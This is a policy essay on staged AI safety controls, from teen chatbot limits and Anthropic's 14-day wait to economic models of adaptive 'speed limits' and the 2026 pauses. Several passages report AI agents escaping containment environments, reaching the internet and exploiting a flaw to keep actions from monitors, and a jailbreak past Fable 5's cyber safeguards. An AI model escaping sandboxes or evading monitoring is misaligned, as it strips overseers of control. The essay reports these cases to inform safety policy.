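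Some critics thought the ban came too late, but others worried about how suddenly it would take effect. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, said the company had not addressed the psychological effect on young users who had become emotionally dependent on the characters. Their concern is a reason to use a short interim control even when the company could apply the stronger one immediately. A limit that falls over four weeks gives users time to adjust, though Character.AI does not appear to have published evidence that it helped them.

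OpenAI began with the weakest control of the three. From August 2025, ChatGPT showed users a reminder to take a break during long sessions, which they could dismiss. Three weeks later, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A user who took the break might therefore have avoided some risk, but those most absorbed in a conversation were probably the least likely to stop.

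The parental controls that OpenAI added in September were stronger, but only for families who used them. A parent who linked accounts with a teenager could set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of serious distress. Teenagers had to accept the link and could later remove it, though the parent would then receive a notice. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got around the controls within minutes by logging out and creating a new account.

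Age prediction removed the need for a parent to act. OpenAI's software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day the person is active. It applies stricter content rules to likely minors and to users whose age it cannot judge confidently. Adults it misclassifies can verify their age. The system can still mistake a teenager for an adult, so it is a mixed control.

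None of the three companies appears to have published a comparison of minors with and without its interim controls. Their releases show that a stronger control can follow a weaker one, but not how much harm the weaker one prevented. The companies also faced pressure for stronger measures from lawsuits, press reports and regulators throughout, so it is hard to say whether the interim controls sped up the later ones.

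The cases raise doubts about why the stronger control came later. Meta and Character.AI both eventually switched a feature off for teenagers, and neither needed months of engineering to do that for users who had given a teenager's birth date. Identifying minors who had lied about their age was harder, but the companies could have restricted the known minors first and added the others when their age checks were ready. For the known minors, the weaker control was in place while the companies decided what to do, rather than while they built something they needed.

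California has since made one soft control compulsory. Its companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to show a break reminder at least every three hours to users they know are minors, though those users can still ignore it.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic took a similar first step with its own research in late 2026 to address the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then help build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei outlined a law to slow this process and described what the company would do voluntarily in the meantime.

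Under its voluntary rule, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier of capabilities in research aimed at making future models more capable for the first 14 days after training it. The law Amodei proposes would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". The legal wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both the rule and the proposal.

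#### What the wait stops and exempts

The two-week wait prevents Anthropic from using a new model to work on its successor as soon as training ends. Researchers can still use it for alignment, security and other safety work, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports a similar exemption for safety work in the proposed law. Since the rule covers only research use, it does not prevent Anthropic from selling the model during that time.

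Capability research does not stop either. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. During the 14-day wait, the company therefore loses only the extra research help the new model would have given.

That difference may be growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Tech Trenches, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

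#### Why 14 days

Amodei calls the wait a "first small step" and an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting right away on the next generation, and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. Diario TI adds that he presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants a law because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

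Amodei's wider strategy also explains why the company would adopt a control before its competitors but keep it limited. He hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is the leading company. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model would put that lead at risk if competitors did not follow. Amodei rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

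Global News, which carried a Reuters report, interprets the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before the essay appeared. Commercial pressure and the strategic argument are both reasons for a short wait, so the choice of 14 days doesn't show which mattered more.

#### How much delay it buys

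Critics have mostly attacked the length of the wait. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop developing such systems altogether, calculates that even if each wait halted all progress for 14 days and humans lost control after six more generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. He disagrees that Anthropic should adopt a longer wait only if competitors do, because in his view a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome.

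Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, are more favourable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible". In the group's model, if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland describes as generous.

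Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to study a later milestone, superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. That is about 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for the shorter wait and 2.1 for the longer one, so a short wait is not disproportionately weak. Both delays are still much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei's first essay on the subject argued could greatly reduce the risk. The two analyses use the same model, so they do not independently confirm each other.

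Others want a different kind of control. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company listed its shares.

#### Whether anyone can check it

The 14-day wait is a voluntary pledge, so it is a soft control on the company even if managers enforce it on researchers. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The same experiment might make a model both easier to supervise and more capable, so the exemption for safety work could cover a lot. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases. But according to Tech Trenches, he does not say that anyone will check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model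 or publish the log.

Anthropic has outsiders who might do this. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises that commitment but thinks AI companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

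A log would matter for learning as well as trust. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for longer ones, which is close to Karnofsky's argument for early release. A future regulator would learn more from this practice if Anthropic recorded how much the wait slowed its research, how often staff asked for exemptions and how hard it was to separate safety work from capability work. Without those records, other companies and lawmakers would learn little except that Anthropic says it waited.

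#### The six-week delay

Amodei also announced in the same essay that Anthropic was postponing pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Some news reports described this as a six-week delay to a release. The company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

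Both measures are closer to withholding than to soft first, since Anthropic postpones the risky step until the safeguards are ready. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how the company used the delay to set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that total does not show how serious they were. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were moving. Many came from the teams that build the models, so the delay freed people to work on the controls.

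Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. That delay is a poor measure of the whole benefit, because extra work that makes a model harder to steal reduces risk even if the model arrives at almost the same time.

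Outsiders have some evidence that the postponement is real. Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches, though otherwise scornful of the announcement, believes there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it also notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough.

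The delay did not stop Anthropic from releasing updated versions of its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

The 14-day wait has no target date for its replacement. Amodei's stronger control is a law requiring a 60-to-90-day wait, and Tech Trenches notes that he named no bill, sponsor or committee for it.

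## Restricting first and relaxing later

Restricting first means setting a hard limit and loosening it as evidence arrives. Supporters argue that some harms are irreversible and that people will understand the technology better later. A decision-maker who waits can still go ahead next year, but may not be able to reverse a decision to go ahead. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

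AI releases vary in how much of them can be undone. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Nor can it make an attacker forget a software flaw the model helped find. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats research itself as irreversible, since people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

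A restriction can be hard to reverse too. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government choosing when to make a single, permanent cut in emissions. Pollution does lasting damage, which favours cutting early, but the cut has unrecoverable costs, such as lost jobs and new equipment, which favour waiting for more information. The government doesn't know whether the cost of pollution is tending to rise or fall, so it updates its beliefs as it observes that cost. Its best policy is to act once it is confident enough that the cost is rising, and it should require more confidence as time passes.

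In this model, more uncertainty can mean a longer or a shorter wait. Larger random swings in the cost delay the best date for the cut, while a steeper possible trend, up or down, brings it forward on average. But the government in the model can act only once. A limit on an AI product has much smaller unrecoverable costs if it can be lifted next month, so the case for restricting first is strongest when the limit really is temporary.

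### A two-period example

Suppose a technology is safe with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. At full scale it yields +1 in each of two periods if it is safe and −3 if it is harmful. A smaller release yields a proportionally smaller gain or loss. The scale can grow but not shrink.

Releasing at full scale now has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per period, or 0.4 over both periods. Learning after the first period that the technology is harmful would not help, because nobody could scale it back.

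If the decision-maker waits one period and learns the truth, it releases the technology only if it is safe. The expected value of waiting is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, twice that of full release, even though nobody benefits in the first period. If the wait reveals nothing, the decision-maker faces the same odds with only one period left, and the value falls to 0.2.

A third choice is to release at one-tenth scale. This yields 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 in the first period. If the trial reveals whether the technology is safe, a safe one goes to full scale and adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A harmful one stays at one-tenth scale, because its scale cannot be reduced, and subtracts 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The total is 0.76.

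| Choice | What the first period reveals | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full release now | Makes no difference | 0.4 |
| Wait | The truth | 0.8 |
| Wait | Nothing | 0.2 |
| One-tenth release | The truth | 0.76 |
| One-tenth release | Nothing | 0.22 |

These results depend on irreversibility. If the decision-maker could withdraw a harmful technology after one period, a full release that revealed the truth would be worth 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, more than any other choice.

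The chance of learning the truth matters just as much. Waiting or running a limited trial is better than full release only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of revealing the truth. If waiting and the trial are equally likely to reveal it, the trial is never the single best choice, because either waiting or full release does at least as well. The trial therefore has to teach the decision-maker something they could not learn without it. A trial that is certain to reveal the truth is better than waiting unless waiting has more than about a 93% chance of revealing it.

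A trial should also be as small as possible while still giving an answer. A trial that reveals the truth at a scale of x is worth 0.8 − 0.4x, so each extra user lowers its value. But a very small trial may miss a rare harm.

If the technology is initially more than about 86% likely to be safe, releasing it fully now is worth more than waiting, even if waiting would certainly reveal whether it is safe.

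A firm may rank these options differently from society. If it receives all the benefit but bears only a third of the harm, full release is worth 1.2 to the firm, the informative trial 0.84 and an informative wait 0.8. The firm would choose full release, which is the worst of the three for society. A regulator that wants the benefits of learning therefore has to deal with a firm that prefers not to wait for them.

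### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse a general version of this problem. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. In each period a firm chooses the technology's level, such as how widely to deploy an AI system or how far to develop it, and can never lower it afterwards. A higher level increases the benefit or the harm. The firm either captures more of the gains than the rest of society or bears less of the losses, so it is more willing to take risks than society is.

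The firm and the regulator learn by doing as the level rises, and by waiting as time passes at a fixed level. The two kinds of learning can interact, since some side effects may appear only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and perhaps more, but the regulator can't tell how much more.

The regulator may tax the technology, subsidise it or forbid it above some level. Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is a cap that changes over time. In each period the regulator works out what level of the technology it would choose itself, given the evidence it has, and sets the cap there. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying anything, but faces a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it. The cap can rise faster after good news and may not rise at all after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive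 speed limit because it controls how much the technology can grow from one period to the next.

In the two-period example, the cap might be one-tenth of full scale in the first period. It would rise to full scale if the trial showed that the technology was safe and stay at one-tenth otherwise.

#### The worst-case result

The first theorem concerns a regulator that doesn't know the firm's exact preferences or what the firm will learn. A policy's worst case is how society would fare if the firm's private information and preferences were the worst possible for that policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

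The proof has two parts. First, the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy could then do better than letting the regulator steer the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee a better outcome than that.

Second, the speed limit never does worse than this benchmark. It could do worse only if the firm chose a level below the cap when society would be better off at the cap. But the firm is keener on the technology than society is, so if it has seen something worrying enough to hold back, society also gains from the caution.

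This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't ensure a good outcome. Another policy might do better on average if the regulator knew more about the firm. The theorem also doesn't say how high the cap should be, which depends on the evidence. In the two-period example, if neither waiting nor a trial would reveal anything, the regulator would set no cap and allow full release at once.

A tax on each further step of development can do much worse than a hard limit. In their 2024 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo describe "weak optimism", in which a firm keeps becoming just hopeful enough to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Rare and extreme harms produce this pattern because each month without harm looks like evidence of safety. A hard limit stops the firm no matter how hopeful it is.

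The 2024 paper recommends a fixed fee for starting risky research, no further tax up to a limit, and a ban above that limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators let firms test new products under supervision. When the regulator is also learning, the limit should move, but only when the regulator's own beliefs change. A company's growing confidence would not justify moving it without evidence that persuades the regulator.

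#### Time-consistency

A policy is time-consistent if the regulator still wants to follow it when the time comes. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's strict definition, the regulator must never have a later alternative that does at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. This applies even at points the regulator did not expect to reach under the original plan.

Threats often fail this test. Suppose the regulator in the two-period example tells the firm that if it hides test results, the cap will stay at one-tenth even if the technology proves safe. Once everyone knows the technology is safe, society would lose 0.9 units if the regulator carried out the threat. The firm can foresee that the regulator will be tempted to back down, so the threat may not deter the firm.

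An adaptive speed limit doesn't depend on such threats. It rises exactly when a regulator acting for society would want it to. The second theorem states that, if there is a finite number of technology levels, this is the only policy that is both time-consistent and best in the worst case when the firm's learning and preferences are uncertain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo identify three ways other policies can fail. A firm might speed up or slow down to influence later rules. The regulator might design a strict rule for one kind of firm, then learn enough to rule out that kind. Or the regulator might no longer gain from following through once the technology has grown.

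#### The assumptions that carry the results

Both theorems depend on the firm wanting to go at least as fast as society would like. If fear of lawsuits or bad publicity made the firm more cautious than that, a cap could not speed it up. The theorems also depend on releases being irreversible. A regulator that could easily undo a release would have less reason to limit it in advance.

In the model, enforcement is perfect because the regulator can see the firm's level and impose a penalty large enough that the firm never exceeds the cap. There is only one firm, so no competitor can go ahead while it waits. The regulator's only aim is society's welfare, so lobbying, elections and fear of blame don't affect its decisions. These assumptions matter more for AI than the technical ones, because companies compete across borders and regulators can't easily see what happens inside them.

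Classifying a technology as either beneficial or harmful is another simplification. The same AI model can help one person fix a security flaw and another exploit it, so a regulator may want to limit particular uses rather than the whole technology.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The current version of their paper is dated 2 June 2026, before that summer's security incidents.

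Going slowly allows time for remedies as well as learning. In an extension of the model, researchers can find ways to make a harmful technology safe over time, though this may be less likely at a larger scale. In the two-period example, if waiting reveals nothing but gives researchers a chance to fix a harmful technology, and no fix is possible after full release, then waiting is better than full release when the chance of a fix is above 25%.

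#### How earlier models differ

The earlier economic models consider one kind of learning at a time. According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, Acemoglu and Lensman study learning by waiting, in which public evidence arrives at a pace that neither the firm nor the regulator affects. Guerreiro and co-authors study learning by doing, and so does Gans. In Gans's model, evidence appears only if someone adopts the technology.

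If evidence arrives over time even if nobody uses the system, a temporary ban may be best, because a trial would add risk without adding knowledge. But if evidence comes only from use, nobody learns anything during a ban. In the two-period example, such a ban would be worth 0.2 and an informative trial 0.76. AI developers learn in both ways. They can test a model for weeks before releasing it, but millions of users will also try things that no tester thought of.

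Gans also allows for liability, which makes firms pay for harm after it happens, while Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it out. Liability could reduce the need for a cap by making the firm bear more of the harm, though a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone sees the same evidence, whereas in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm learns things that the regulator doesn't.

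### How companies and the US government have restricted AI

The theory suggests two questions about any restriction: what evidence would justify relaxing it, and who would judge that evidence. The table gives the answers for five restrictions and one proposal. The 2026 measures followed incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment environments or people bypassed a model's safeguards.

| Restriction | What had to happen before it eased | Result |
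|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests had to rule out dangerous help with weapons | The safeguards stayed but became more precise |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government had to accept new safeguards and commitments | Access returned after 19 days |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Internal work had to meet stricter controls | The largest planned training run went ahead from 28 August |
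| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | The company had to be confident in added safeguards | Training resumed after 11 days |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features, September 2026 | OpenAI planned to widen access in stages | The public version refused advanced requests |
| OpenAI's proposed cap on superintelligence, November 2026 | Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards at each threshold | No limit yet in force |

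#### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, ASL-3, before it had determined that the model needed that level. Tests had clearly shown that earlier models did not give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out such help from Opus 4. It therefore added classifiers to block it, strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights and continued testing.

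The stricter protections would stay unless further study showed that the model didn't need them. They barely affected most users because they covered a narrow subject. Anthropic later applied ASL-3 to other models and made the classifiers more precise. In September 2025 it reported that it had halved the classifiers' false alarms since May. This meant fewer harmless requests were blocked, while the protection against dangerous ones stayed.

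#### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The restriction on Claude Fable 5 was much blunter. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

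Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that unlocks a specific behaviour rather than a whole class of them (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). It also argued that developers would find it extremely difficult to release advanced models if every isolated jailbreak led to a model's withdrawal (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls*, 2026).

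The dispute was partly about whether any company could meet the condition for the model's return. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If the government had required full resistance, a temporary suspension would have become permanent.

In practice the government accepted less. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model. It also promised to give officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. According to CyberScoop, the return resulted from weeks of negotiation and an agreement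 with the Commerce Department.

The suspension probably didn't prevent much harm. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same software flaws as Fable 5, and every model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration. Attackers could therefore have used other systems. But this evidence comes from Anthropic, which was defending itself, and the government did not have it when it acted. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers a single technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

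Both sides also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak's seriousness depends on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A government that adopted such a scale could say in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension and what repair would end it.

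#### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI restricted its own research twice within two months. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

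The September pause was wider and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

While training was paused, OpenAI blocked internet access from its research environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had not found an internet route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed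 on 1 October.

This is close to what the option-value argument recommends, because OpenAI stopped a risky activity and ran a smaller, contained test that changed what it did next. The weakness is that OpenAI itself chose the tests and decided when it was confident enough, and it announced the restart only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports.

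Outside evaluators had reason to want a closer look. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October the evaluators said they had not verified the repairs.

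#### GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it restricted particular abilities rather than the whole model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Other customers could use Astra for ordinary work, but the public version refused advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme and introduce less restrictive safeguards.

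Such a release keeps most of the benefit and lets the company learn from the testers. But their experience may not predict the effects of wider access, because selected security professionals will probably behave differently from the people the limit is meant to stop. Their use can reveal more about whether the safeguards obstruct legitimate work than about whether they would stop criminals.

#### A cap that rises with confidence

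On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman wrote the same day that these limits could rise later, as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

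The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. He called for common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

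OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A shared score would make a cap easier to define, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity cap while making its models more capable in other ways. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

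OpenAI's proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, since both let the permitted level of a technology rise with evidence. But in their model a regulator acting for society judges the evidence and enforces the cap, whereas OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies. Altman and Brockman do not name a verifier or a penalty. Until they do, the proposed cap would be a soft control on the companies. Amodei's proposed law would instead let public agencies or licensed evaluators block training or release.

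### Lost benefits

A restriction brings a certain loss and an uncertain benefit. In the two-period example, the technology turns out to be safe four times in five, and each time society has lost a full unit by waiting. At these odds, most restrictions will look like mistakes afterwards, even if they were right at the time. A restriction can also reduce safety. For example, people who defend computer systems could not use Fable 5 during its suspension.

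This loss matters less when the technology lasts longer. With ten periods instead of two, full release now is worth 2, and a one-period wait that reveals the truth is worth 7.2. A wait that reveals nothing is worth 1.8, so it loses a tenth of the value of full release rather than half. The objection is much stronger against a restriction that is repeatedly extended while nobody learns anything from it. A decision-maker can partly answer it by saying at the start which tests or repairs will happen during the restriction.

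### Rivals who do not stop

A company that restricts itself may simply lose the market to a competitor. Suppose that whoever releases first takes the whole market, and that a rival's version of the technology is only 70% likely to be safe. The rival's full release is then worth −0.4 to society. Waiting to learn more is better than the careful company releasing immediately only if the chance that the rival releases first is below one in three.

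If the rival's version is just as safe, however, society does no worse when the rival releases it than if the careful company had released the technology itself, and society gains whenever the rival stays out. The careful company still loses business by waiting, so it may refuse to wait even when society would benefit.

OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Competition also limits how far Anthropic will go alone, as with its 14-day research wait and its February 2026 decision to drop an earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Shared limits would reduce the problem if companies could check that others followed them. Without such limits, short pauses for specific repairs are easier to defend than long ones because rivals have less time to take advantage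 of them.

### Limits that are too blunt

Early limits are often crude because the people who set them can't yet separate the dangerous uses from the harmless ones. The order on Fable 5 applied to foreign nationals, but everyone lost access. The classifier that replaced it was narrower, but Anthropic acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also notes.

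Some users thought Fable 5 was much worse after its return. BridgeMind, a group that tests AI models, reported that its debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and its score for restructuring code fell from 73.6 to 38.4. The group blamed the new safeguards for passing too many tasks to the older model. Nobody had independently verified these results, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*.

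A developer can deliberately choose a blunt control. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier then usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic accepted more false alarms so that it could release the model's other abilities widely, which may be better for users than withholding the model. This justification holds only if the developer keeps making the limit more precise, as Anthropic did after applying ASL-3.

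### Pressure to relax early

A restriction looks less necessary with each week that passes without a disaster, because the people it burdens notice the burden every day and nobody can point to a disaster it prevented. But if disasters are rare, a few weeks without one are very weak evidence that the system is safe. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous system causes a disaster with probability 1 in 1,000 each week. After 12 weeks of full use without a disaster, the chance that the system is dangerous has fallen only to 19.8%. Twelve such weeks under a restriction that prevents disasters would be even weaker evidence.

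Any cap that rises with "confidence" can be raised without better evidence, because confidence can also grow when a company's staff get used to the risk or its competitors catch up. Pachocki's demand for a concrete milestone in monitoring is more useful, since a company could fail to reach it however confident it was.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem is only a partial reply. It shows that a regulator acting for society would have no reason to abandon the speed limit, but it doesn't cover a regulator under political pressure or a company that profits from relaxing its own rule. In those cases, it matters more that someone without a stake in the release checks the evidence before the limit rises. The US government had its own researchers test Fable 5's new safeguards, whereas OpenAI restarted training on its own judgment.

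## Whether a weak control helps or hinders a strong one

In the payment example, shipping the prompt first causes more harm than waiting if it raises the chance that the spending limit never arrives by more than about 4.4 percentage points. Nobody appears to have measured this chance for an AI control. The closest evidence comes from psychology, environmental policy and the first few years of AI regulation.

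### How one control can affect the next

A weak control can make a strong one easier to build. To show a confirmation prompt, the payment company needs code that intercepts each payment before the money moves, and the spending limit needs the same code. The prompt's record of refused payments may help too. Similarly, officials who read companies' voluntary safety reports learn what a law should require, and an institute that starts by advising companies could later inspect them.

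A weak control can also make companies more willing to support a stronger one. A developer that already tests its models because of a pledge would spend little more if a law required testing, and it might welcome the law because its competitors would have to spend the same. Auditors and security firms that get work from the pledge may support the law too.

But if complaints fall after the prompt appears, managers may decide that users no longer need the limit and give the engineers other work. Legislators who have spent a year negotiating a disclosure law may not want to reopen the subject, and campaigners may have no money left to persuade them. Companies sometimes offer a pledge to head off a statute, and the pledge could persuade legislators that they don't need one even if it also teaches officials how to write it. Once a weak rule is in force, the firms that have adapted to it and the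 consultants who help them comply have a reason to defend it.

### Small requests and large ones

Some people hope that a weak rule will prepare politicians for a strong one, much as people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, which is called the "foot-in-the-door" effect. In a study published in 1966, Freedman and Fraser asked Californian housewives to let a team of men into their homes to catalogue household products. Of the women who had not been contacted before, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap a few days earlier.

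Later research found a weaker effect. Beaman and co-authors pooled fifteen years of experiments in a 1983 meta-analysis and found mixed results, some of them the opposite of what was predicted. A second meta-analysis, *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions, and the request had to serve a prosocial cause. Ferguson (2024) likewise found that one good deed led reliably to another only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment in two countries. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

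A correlation of 0.17, which psychologists call small, is roughly the difference between 42% and 58% of people agreeing. An effect of that size would matter a great deal for AI laws, but there is little reason to assume it applies to them. The experiments concern one person who agrees twice, often within days. A legislature has hundreds of members, many of whom may have left before the second vote, and lobbyists try to influence them between votes.

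### Nudges and support for a carbon tax

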